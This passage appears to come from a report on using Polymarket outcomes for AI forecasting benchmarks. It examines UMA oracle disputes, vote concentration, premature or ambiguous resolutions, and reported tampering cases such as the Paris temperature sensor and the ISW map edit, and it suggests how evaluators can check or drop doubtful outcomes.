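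A contract list that Polymarket published in late 2026 includes both the new system and the older one. The company's guidance still gives the $750 bond and the two-hour window, and describes the process as "decentralized, permissionless". That description fits the disputes and the voting better than it fits the rest of the new design.

### How often anyone disputes an outcome

Nechepurenko's data run to 30 November 2025 and cover 185,550 questions, 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, so about 1% of proposals were disputed. 253 of the disputes came at the replacement-request stage, when a token vote normally decides the market. At the end of the period, 29,430 questions had no final outcome, many because they had only recently opened.

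Disputes may be rare because most questions are easy to settle, or because few people check the proposed answers. In one group of markets, the first proposal matched the final answer more than 99.7% of the time in each month from September to November 2025, but we cannot tell from this figure which explanation is right. An undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final answer, so an error that nobody challenged still counts as a match.

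A small number of blockchain addresses also submit most of the proposed outcomes. In the same markets in November 2025, 89 addresses submitted 27,378 proposals, with one address submitting 45% of them and the top five submitting 71%. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher. If the busiest proposer habitually misread one kind of rule, the same error could appear in many outcomes.

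An evaluator can test for this by checking a random sample of undisputed outcomes against the rules and the source. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if a check of 100 outcomes finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Rules that change after trading starts

When something unforeseen happens, Polymarket sometimes adds a clarifying note headed "Additional context" to a market's rules. The note must not change the question's fundamental intent, and voters are supposed to consider it.

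Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators on 1,350 questions, fewer than 1% of the total. Some questions have a replacement request as well as the original, so matching clarifications to requests gave 1,711 pairs. In 83% of these pairs, the clarification came after the request was created but before the first proposed answer. The program usually creates the request when the market opens, so most of these clarifications appeared during trading. Another 6% came after a dispute had reset the market and before the next proposal. In 3%, the clarification came after the request had been settled, though the record does not show whether it had any effect.

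Anyone who forecast before a clarification read different rules, so an evaluator should save the rules as they stood when each forecast was made. This matters even more in a backtest. Suppose the question about the river Osk were on Polymarket, and a note added in February allowed readings from the backup gauge. A model that saw this note while forecasting as of 1 January would learn that the main gauge had probably failed.

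### The dates behind "resolved at"

Datasets of past markets often give a single resolution date for each question. In a disputed market, this date can be several days after the answer became public. The river market might go as follows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 December | Polymarket opens the market, and the program sends UMA a request |
| 11 February, 18:40 | The river passes 4 metres |
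| 11 February, 19:10 | The flood agency's website lists the reading |
| 11 February, 20:00 | Someone proposes Yes |
| 11 February, 21:30 | A trader disputes the proposal, and the program opens a replacement request |
| 11 February, 21:50 | Someone proposes Yes again |
| 11 February, 23:15 | A trader disputes the new proposal |
| 13 February | The debate ends and voting begins |
| 15 February | Voting ends, and the market records Yes |
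| 20 February | A trader collects the winnings |

An evaluator who treats 15 February as the moment the answer became known might accept forecasts from 12 to 14 February, when anyone could read about the flood. They might also give the question to a model with a training cutoff of 13 February, although its training data could include news reports from 12 February. The market price would be misleading too, because from the night of 11 February it would mostly reflect what traders expected the voters to do.

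Blockchain timestamps don't show when a question could first have been settled. Nechepurenko could not establish when the source published the answer, or when the rules first allowed one, for any of the 185,550 questions. Evaluators who need those dates have to collect them from the sources. In Polymarket's newer systems, the median time from request to first proposal ranged from 2 to 8.6 days, but Nechepurenko warns against reading this as a settlement delay, because most requests are made long before the event. After a dispute reset the market, the median wait for a new proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes. A dispute on the replacement request typically added another three or four days.

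### What it costs to buy an outcome

The vote can be trusted only if corrupting it would be unprofitable. UMA's *Known Issues* states this condition as a requirement that the cost of corruption stay above the profit from corruption.

An attacker profits by buying contracts that should be worthless. Once the river has risen, No contracts might sell for 2 cents. An attacker could buy a million of them for $20,000 and would receive $1 million if the vote went to No. The attacker cannot win more than other people have at risk, so Liu and colleagues use a market's open interest, the total value of its active positions, as an upper limit on the gain. The possible gain increases with the size of the market, but the stake that protects the market does not automatically increase.

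Suppose an attacker has to control 65% of the staked tokens to decide the vote. If G is the attacker's possible gain and S is the value of all staked tokens, the vote is safe when 0.65 × S is at least G, which means S must be at least G ÷ 0.65. A market with a possible gain of $6.5 million therefore needs at least $10 million in staked tokens. If holders have staked only $6 million, control costs $3.9 million and the attack could be profitable.

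The same staked tokens protect every market under dispute at the time. With $6 million staked, control costs $3.9 million, so an attacker would lose money by corrupting a single market with a possible gain of $2 million. Corrupting three such markets in the same round could gain $6 million for the same $3.9 million.

Liu and colleagues applied the single-market test to 3,029 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged before June 2026, using the open interest and the stakes at the time. In 24 of them (0.8%), the possible gain exceeded the cost of controlling the vote. This does not mean anyone attacked those markets, and open interest probably overstates what one person could win.

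In another respect, the test overstates the cost of attacking UMA. An attacker who buys $3.9 million of tokens still owns them after the vote, so the real cost is however much they fall in value. UMA assumes that people would stop trusting a corrupted oracle and that its token would lose value. If the price fell by 40%, the attacker would lose $1.56 million. The 0.1% penalty would not add to this loss, because it applies to whoever votes against the winning answer. After a successful attack, honest voters would pay it and the attacker would receive a share.

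An attacker may be able to bribe token holders instead of buying their tokens. UMA acknowledges that bribes could cost much less, in which case its economic guarantee may fail. Some holders may also have bets on the market they are judging.

### Reviewing the vote afterwards

Liu and colleagues object to UMA mainly because the winning vote defines the correct answer. If an attacker controls the vote, there is no independent check on the result. A fall in the token's price is an unreliable punishment because its size doesn't depend on what the attacker gained, and it doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

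One proposed design would add a review by a trusted authority. People would propose and challenge answers much as they do now. When someone challenged an answer, the system would estimate the possible gain, calculate the stake required and offer voters a reward for committing that much. If too few committed, the vote would wait. Otherwise the vote would settle the market immediately, but the tokens behind the winning answer would stay locked for a period (48 hours in the simulation). During that time anyone could post a bond and ask the authority to review the result. If the authority found that the voters had chosen the wrong answer, it would take their locked tokens and use them to compensate the traders who had lost.

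To estimate the rewards, Liu and colleagues simulated each challenged market 1,000 times, leaving out the 24 that were too large to protect. They assumed that checking the evidence costs a voter on average $0.20 with help from AI, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about twenty minutes. For 99% of the markets, the required reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively, so one forfeited $750 bond would cover it in each case.

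Those figures include only the payments to voters, and the simulation does not estimate the cost of the reviews. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders often have enough stake to protect a market, so the design would not necessarily spread the decision more widely. The security argument assumes that someone reports every corrupted vote and that the authority always judges correctly. It also covers only questions with a clear right answer, not disputes over what the rules mean.

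The review would not reverse the outcome either. Traders would get compensation, but the market would still show the wrong answer, and a forecaster who favored the right one would still lose points when scored against it. An evaluator could use the authority's findings to correct the data.

Polymarket already has some power to intervene. Nechepurenko found 17 recorded cases of an operator pausing or flagging a market, and ten other administrative actions. But OpenZeppelin describes the new system's override as a fallback for stuck requests, not as an appeal against a vote.

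### Other ways to settle a market

Liu and colleagues compare UMA with several other designs, according to who supplies an answer and who decides when somebody challenges it.

| Design | Who supplies the answer | Who decides a challenge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | The company | The company | Staff have to deal with every market, and traders have to trust them |
| Chainlink price feeds | A program reading fixed data | The same program | Works only where a feed contains the answer |
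| Reality.eth | Members of the public, who post bonds | A trusted operator | The operator has to handle every challenge |
| UMA | Proposers, who post bonds | Token holders, by vote | Nothing independent checks the vote |
| Augur | Members of the public | Token holders, who stake tokens on competing answers | Nothing independent checks the result |
| Liu and colleagues' proposal | Members of the public, who post bonds | Token holders, with a possible review | Nobody has run it with real money |

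Polymarket uses Chainlink for markets on whether a price will go up or down over a set period, such as an hour. The program compares the average price over a short window at the start with the same average at the end. It records Up if the final average is equal or higher, and Down otherwise. This requires no human judgment, but a trader who can move the price during either window can still change the outcome.

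An evaluator who writes a few hundred questions a season can have staff read the rules and settle them, as Kalshi does. For thousands of questions built from public datasets, a program that reads the data is cheaper and more consistent. Evaluators have little reason to set up their own token vote, but they encounter one when they use Polymarket's questions and prices. They can limit the risk by checking the disputed outcomes by hand. At a dispute rate of about 1%, a benchmark with 1,500 Polymarket questions would have roughly 15 to check.

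## What the record of oracle disputes shows

Traders dispute Polymarket outcomes for several reasons, and an evaluator has to treat disputed questions in a benchmark differently depending on the reason. Often someone has proposed an answer before the question can be resolved. In other cases traders disagree about what a word means, they learn a decisive fact only after the deadline, or a contest has two winners. Occasionally token holders vote against clear evidence, which puts a wrong answer into the data.

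### How many disputes there are

Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in mid-May, that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had triggered disputes in 2026. That was already more than in all of 2025 (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*, Outlook Money's summary of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that 230 contracts went through the dispute process in April, compared with 79 six months earlier. Trading also grew, reaching $26.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 90% more than in the previous quarter (ReadOn, 2026, *Strange Judges*), so the rise in disputes doesn't show that the questions have become worse.

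According to ReadOn, Polymarket responded to the criticism by saying that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a token vote. This fits Nechepurenko's data, in which the disputes that normally lead to a binding vote affected about 0.14% of all questions.

Evaluators may miss some disputes if they rely on Polymarket's own data feed, so it is safer to check the blockchain as well. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, downloaded 140,582 markets in October 2025 and found 558 whose status field contained the word "disputed". Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes on the blockchain up to the end of November 2025. Some markets had two disputes, and the later cutoff adds a few more, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

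### Proposals made too early

More than half of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues counted ended in "too early", so premature proposals are the most common cause of disputes that reach a vote. In a typical example, traders could bet on whether Donald Trump would announce a reduction in tariffs on China by 22 May 2026. Somebody proposed an answer, a trader challenged it, and Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, which tracks votes, showed 100% for "too early".

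These disputes do little harm to an evaluator's data, because the eventual outcome is about as reliable as an undisputed one. The evaluator mainly has to avoid writing a program that looks up the first vote on the question, because that vote's result is neither Yes nor No.

Dropping every disputed question would discard many sound ones, and probably not at random. People are more likely to propose an answer early after an event that resembles a Yes, such as a half-finished deal or a hint from an official. Good and bad forecasters often differ on these questions.

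Disputes seem hard to predict from a market's rules. Wen and colleagues gave four language models from 2025 or earlier the rules of 549 markets that traders later disputed and 549 that they didn't, and asked which were which. The best model was right 57% of the time, and two did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. Hasty proposals are common and may also help explain the result, since the rules don't show whether a proposer will be impatient. Newer models might do better, but an evaluator should not expect to avoid future disputes by screening the wording alone.

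### The mineral deal and a vote against the evidence

A premature proposal can still produce a wrong outcome if the voters accept it. This happened in March 2025 in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, which had a trading volume of about $7 million. The two governments had not reached a qualifying agreement, and Polymarket had published a clarification that it was therefore too early to settle the question.

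Somebody proposed Yes anyway, and a trader challenged it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens then cast a substantial number of votes for Yes, which became the recorded outcome. Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a settlement failure because public evidence showed that the market was not ready to settle.

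Afterwards, people argued about the vote and who should cover the losses. Polymarket admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It called the situation unprecedented and promised to work with UMA to prevent another. But it said "this wasn't a market failure" and refused to give refunds.

Under UMA's rules an answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens, so unless the large holder owned most of them, many other people also chose Yes. Some may have believed it was right, while others may have expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for voting against the winner. Their motives matter to the traders who lost money, but either way the evaluator gives a bad score to a forecaster who assigned the deal a low probability and was right that no agreement had been reached.

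The evaluator can correct the data here with some confidence, because the rules, the public evidence and the platform's clarification all support the same outcome. The other three large disputes are less clear.

### Zelensky's suit and other undefined words

In 2025 Polymarket traders exchanged over $200 million on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", which covered the Ukrainian president's public appearances between 22 May and 30 June. During that period Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some people called this a suit, but others disagreed because, according to Wen and colleagues, the outfit lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie.

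Traders proposed and disputed both Yes and No, and the token holders eventually voted No. Those who had bet on Yes complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the decision was subjective. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the claims of manipulation.

Both sides had seen the same clothes and disagreed only about whether they counted as a "suit", so more evidence would not have helped. A forecaster could have predicted exactly what Zelensky would wear to the summit and still had to guess how anonymous voters would classify it. The recorded No is defensible, but scoring forecasters against it measures very little of what they know about Ukraine or its president.

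Traders have had similar arguments over other ordinary words. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* described a dispute over whether Polymarket's American platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers. Traders also disagreed about whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah, the militant group. Osipovich and Kessler interviewed a man who lost a $567 bet against a ceasefire, although he thought the rules supported him.

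When two platforms list the same event, comparing their answers is an easy way to find ambiguous words. After the rapper Cardi B danced onstage at the 2026 Super Bowl, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi argued over whether this was a "performance". According to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket decided that it was, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds. An evaluator could therefore score forecasters on Polymarket's version of the question but not on Kalshi's.

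### Two winners

Sometimes the words are clear but the event doesn't fit the available answers. The 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship ended with two declared winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Polymarket had a separate Yes-or-No contract for each possible champion, and its system allows exactly one contract in such a group to resolve as true, so the platform had to choose one of the two men (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*).

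A forecaster who gave Carlsen a 60% chance and Nepomniachtchi 10% would have squared errors totaling 0.17 across the two contracts if Carlsen's resolved as true, and 1.17 if Nepomniachtchi's did. Neither total is a fair measure of the forecast, so an evaluator should drop the question or use a scoring method that allows for shared outcomes.

### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is an American company known for its large holdings of bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of questions on whether the company would sell any, each with a different deadline. The question with a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026 drew more than $60 million in trading volume.

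The next day, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, its first sale since 2022. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that the sale closed before the deadline. Traders challenged two successive proposals of No, and the question went to a token vote. On 1 June, after the deadline, Polymarket told voters in a published note that no company statement, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." The token holders voted No.

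Traders on the Yes side argued that, under the rules, the date of the sale mattered and the date of the filing didn't. Polymarket's note made public confirmation part of the test. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* treats the note as a change to the rules. Polymarket could reasonably want a fixed point after which new evidence stops counting, because otherwise a No might never be final. But if the rules hadn't stated that condition before the deadline, the Yes side had the better argument, because a sale on 28 May met the 31 May deadline regardless of when the company reported it.

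The same sale also counted as a Yes on Polymarket's questions with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, which resolved without dispute because the disclosure came before those dates.

Suppose an AI system had given the sale by 31 May a probability of 5%, and another had given it 40%.

| Forecast of a sale by 31 May | Brier score, recorded outcome No | Brier score if voters had chosen Yes |
|---|---|---|
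| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 40% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |

The first system wins by about 0.16 with the recorded No, but would have lost by 0.54 with a Yes. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the choice between No and Yes changes the first system's average by 0.009. If that system had also given 10% to a sale by 30 June, it would have scored 0.81 on that question, so the same trade would have given it an excellent score on one question and a terrible score on the other.

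These scores are consistent if the evaluator treats the questions as forecasts of public confirmation, but misleading if the evaluator describes them as forecasts of what the company would do. Polymarket published its interpretation after the deadline, too late for any forecaster to use, so it is fairest to leave the May question out of the main comparison.

Even when an event is public, traders can dispute whether it happened before a deadline. Traders bet more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March that neither side had been paid, because traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack. An evaluator can settle this kind of dispute later if reliable reports establish the time.

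### The Iran peace deal

The dispute over a peace deal between the United States and Iran was about both a word and a date. The disputed question was whether the countries would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. Polymarket again offered several deadlines, and traders had exchanged more than $345 million across them by that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

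Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 15, 2026?* (2026) reproduces the rules. A deal qualified if it explicitly indicated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. An explicitly temporary deal, such as an extension of April's two-week ceasefire, did not qualify. Both governments had to either sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or clearly and publicly confirm that they had definitely reached a deal. Reports of progress in negotiations did not count.

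On 14 June Trump wrote that the deal with Iran "is now complete". Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. According to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, the memorandum promised "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline.

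Traders who bet on Yes argued that both governments had confirmed a deal in time. Those who bet on No replied that a document with a 60-day negotiating period, which left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions unresolved, could not be permanent. They also argued that the deal had not been confirmed by the deadline. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, told reporters that the American government never officially confirmed a deal, and that Iran withdrew its confirmation before the deadline by saying that issues remained open. On 17 June Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them". The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) notes that he said this after the deadline, during the vote.

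The token holders voted Yes. By the time of the ruling, trading across all the deadlines had reached about $479 million, including $177 million on the 15 June deadline. Losing bettors threatened to sue, and Polymarket did not respond to reporters' questions about the case.

The argument about permanence is weaker than the argument about the date. The rules required an explicit statement that hostilities had ended for good, and the memorandum contained one. They did not require the governments to have settled every issue, or to keep their word afterwards. But there was no signature by 15 June, so a Yes for that date depends on whether a social media post by the president and a statement by an Iranian council amount to clear confirmation by both governments, and on whether Iran took its statement back. An evaluator could accept the Yes that Polymarket recorded for the 30 June deadline, which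 came after the signing, and still regard the 15 June outcome as doubtful.

Polymarket also opened a narrower question on whether the two countries would physically sign the deal by 30 June. Its rules, listed in Struct's *Will the US Iran deal be physically signed by June 30* (2026), exclude electronic signatures and allow each side to sign its own copy. That version is a better test of forecasts of the diplomacy because it leaves voters much less to interpret.

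A doubtful outcome affects the score less when the forecast is close to 50%. On 26 May the contract for 15 June traded at 49 cents. Treated as a 49% forecast, that price has a Brier score of 0.26 if the outcome is Yes and 0.24 if it is No. A 5% forecast would score 0.90 if the outcome is Yes and nearly 0 if it is No, which is almost the full range of the score, as in the Strategy case.

### Who casts the votes

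Critics of the Iran ruling pointed to how few people had decided it. According to Aganihu's analysis, 565 participants voted, the largest held 16.7% of the votes, and the seven largest, who all voted Yes, together held 50.3%. However, The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power was behind Yes. If that margin lasted, at least 98% of the votes outside the top seven also went to Yes, so Yes had a majority even without the seven's votes. The seven may still have influenced how others voted.

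Voting power is often this concentrated. Osipovich and Kessler analyzed blockchain data and found that the ten largest wallets held more than 50% of the votes in most disputes. A separate Bloomberg analysis, which DeFi Rate quotes, found that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of the UMA tokens used in Polymarket votes.

Half of the votes is not enough to impose an answer. Suppose holders vote 80% of the staked tokens and ten wallets cast half of those votes. The ten then control 40% of the stake, less than the 65% needed to pass an answer. If they acted together, they could still block any answer, because everyone else would hold at most 60%.

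Large holders can also influence others by announcing their votes early. Barron's (2026) found that the price of a market about Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Smaller holders who want to avoid UMA's penalty then have a reason to follow.

The other main concern is that the voters may have money on the result. Osipovich and Kessler linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that they also found that at least one voter had a financial stake in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five.

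Barron's found a much higher figure. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had resolved over four months, 36 had at least one voter with an active bet on the question. The two investigations covered different periods and may have counted disputes and matched wallets differently. Both could also have missed voters who trade from accounts that nobody can connect to them, so the true share may be higher.

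In all 36 cases the votes matched the bets. Self-interest could explain this, but honest voters would often produce the same pattern. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is Yes will buy Yes contracts and then vote Yes. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would have to compare the votes with an independent reading of each question and check whether voters with bets were wrong more often than voters without them.

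UMA.rocks, a service that pools people's tokens and accounts for about 8% of votes in recent disputes, dismissed a committee member known as "Scout" after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to betting regularly on disputes while voting on them. Scout openly defended the practice, arguing that voters with no money involved spend "five minutes max" on research. The argument has some merit, since UMA's reward for a correct vote is small and reading the evidence carefully takes time. But a bet on the wrong answer gives a voter just as strong a reason to support it.

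Polymarket's website calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter", and its terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, conceded in March 2026 that the process was "messy" and promised improvements without giving details. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a new lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

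### Which outcomes need a second look

These figures are a reason to check contested votes, but they don't justify discarding all of Polymarket's outcomes. Large holders and interested voters can affect only the questions that reach a vote, and most of those leave little room for a wrong decision. An evaluator can sort the questions by their dispute history.

| History of the question | What the evaluator can do |
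|---|---|
| Nobody disputed the outcome | Accept it, after checking a random sample |
| Traders disputed one proposal and accepted the next | Accept it if a quick look at the source agrees |
| Voters answered "too early" and nobody challenged the later outcome | Accept the later outcome |
| Voters chose Yes or No, and a named source gives the answer | Check the source and correct any error |
| Voters chose Yes or No, and the answer depends on an undefined word | Mark the outcome as doubtful |
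| The decisive fact or the platform's clarification came after the deadline | Mark the outcome as doubtful unless the original rules cover the case |
| The outcome contradicts the platform's own clarification | Read the rules and evidence in full, then correct or drop the question |
| The event had two winners, or the market paid 50-50 | Drop the question or score it as a shared outcome |

The work is manageable. A benchmark of 1,500 questions would probably have about 15 disputed ones. In Nechepurenko's data, roughly 16% of disputes came at the stage that leads to a binding vote, so only two or three of the 15 would need a full reading, and the rest would take a few minutes each. A benchmark built mainly from war and diplomacy would probably take more work, because its questions depend on words like "ceasefire" and "agreement". Sports questions are disputed too, and made up 31.5% of the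 disputed markets that Wen and colleagues classified, the largest share of any category.

As when excluding doubtful questions, the person who does the second reading should record an answer and a reason before seeing any system's forecast.

Correcting an outcome distorts the comparison if the benchmark also scores the market price as a competitor. After Strategy's filing, the contract for 31 May traded at about 12 cents for Yes. If the evaluator changes the outcome to Yes, that price gets a Brier score of 0.77, even though the traders correctly predicted how the vote would settle the contract. Using a price from before the dispute reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because traders may already have allowed for how voters tend to decide. On corrected questions it is better to compare the AI systems only with each other.

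## When the outcome or its source is tampered with

The traders who argued over whether Zelensky's outfit counted as a suit agreed on what he had worn. An outcome can also go wrong because somebody interferes with the event, the source that reports it, or the ruling.

### Three places to interfere

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether the River Osk will rise above 4 metres. The river is going to peak at 3.70, but someone has bet on Yes. They could open a sluice upstream and raise the river to 4.10, lift the gauge's float until the website lists 4.10, or bribe the resolver to enter Yes. In all three cases, a forecaster who gave Yes a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01, but the evaluator's options for dealing with the tampering differ.

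| What the tamperer does | River | Website | Right answer if the question is about the website | Right answer if the question is about the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a sluice (changes the event) | 4.10 m | 4.10 m | Yes | Yes |
| Lifts the float (changes the source) | 3.70 m | 4.10 m | Yes | No |
| Bribes the resolver (changes the ruling) | 3.70 m | 3.70 m | No | No |

A bribed ruling is the easiest to correct, because anyone can reread the website. The same goes for a token vote that contradicts clear evidence, as in the vote on Ukraine's mineral deal. If someone opens a sluice and causes a flood, there is nothing to correct, because the flood did happen and the forecaster failed to foresee the interference.

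In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, changed the outcome of bets on his company's quarterly earnings call. People had bet $84,000 on which words would come up, and he ended the call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong did say the words, so Yes was correct. But a forecaster who had studied earlier calls carefully could have scored much worse than one who guessed that Armstrong was in a playful mood.

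In March 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American prediction markets, asked exchanges to consider whether some contracts are especially easy to manipulate. Their examples included contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as a referee, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* reported in August that the commission was reviewing bets on which words people will say, and that Kalshi had withdrawn them for sports. An evaluator can leave such questions out, since they are a poor test of forecasting skill.

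### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket runs daily markets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until 19 April 2026 it settled them with readings from a single station belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service, at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On the evening of 6 April the reading jumped by 4°C to 22°C, after an afternoon average of 18°C. On 15 April the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, said the humidity plunged at about the same time. He was watching the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies for clients there that pay out under specific conditions. NPR's *French police probe suspected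 weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps that found no such spike at any other station in the area.

The bets are suspicious too. On 15 April, one trader staked $119, 20 times their usual bet, that 18°C would not be the day's high. They made $21,398 and later deleted the account. This implies a price of about half a cent per contract, so the market was more than 99% sure of 18°C when the trader bought. A forecaster who agreed with the market would have a Brier score of about 0.99 on that question, and close to zero without the spike. Reports differ on the 6 April winnings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) gives one user's winnings as $14,000, while *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) puts a user's profit at almost €30,000.

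After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had acted on the sensor data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". That is strong evidence that somebody interfered with the equipment, but the agency has not publicly said who or how. The popular story about a battery-powered hairdryer comes from speculation on internet forums, and nobody has publicly shown that the winning traders went near the sensor.

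The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked" (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). There appear to be no public reports of arrests or charges since then.

Polymarket moved its Paris markets to a station at Le Bourget airport, but they still depend on a single station. It did not cancel the settled bets or refund the losers, so an evaluator who downloads the April outcomes will get the two suspect days too.

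### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes a map of the front lines in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a $1.3 million market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. On 15 November someone edited the map to show Russian control of a key intersection. The market settled in favour of a Russian capture, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Ukraine was still fighting for the town afterwards, and that some bets stood to earn a profit of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract.

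The Institute for the Study of War acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, published on 17 November 2025. It said staff had removed the edit before the next day's work began. The statement does not mention betting.

The institute has confirmed that the edit was improper. The motive is still an allegation, though the timing makes it easy to believe. Responsible Statecraft found that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website the next day, and one unnamed source said the researcher had been fired. The institute did not confirm the firing, and nobody has published evidence that the person who made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

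The reports also disagree about when the edit happened. The institute places it on the night of 15–16 November, Eastern Time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early that morning in Washington. An evaluator who had saved a dated copy of the map every hour could check when the map changed.

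The institute has since started putting a note on the map while staff are editing it, and a second note when the day's changes are final. Readers should treat only the final version as its assessment for that day. Question writers can cite that version, which is better than citing whatever the map shows at a particular minute.

Bettors have raised similar suspicions about Kupiansk, another Ukrainian city. On 29 October, shortly before a market settled, the institute's map showed Russia controlling a railway there, while two rival maps, Deep State and Liveuamap, did not. This disagreement is much weaker evidence, since mapmakers working from incomplete reports of a battle often disagree honestly.

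### Threats against a reporter

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count as a strike.

Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Several strangers wrote to ask for a correction saying that only fragments had fallen. Someone forged an email in which Fabian appeared to agree, and the forgery circulated on social media. An acquaintance of another journalist admitted betting on Polymarket and offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Fabian then received threats on WhatsApp, with details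 about Fabian's family and a claim that the senders stood to lose $900,000. One read, "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie". The Washington Post reviewed that message, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

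The bettors' threats were meant to change the article, and their forged email could have misled whoever had to settle the market even if the article stayed the same. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings to change their reports. That would be very hard for an evaluator to detect, because a bought correction looks like any other correction.

### What the source reports or what happened

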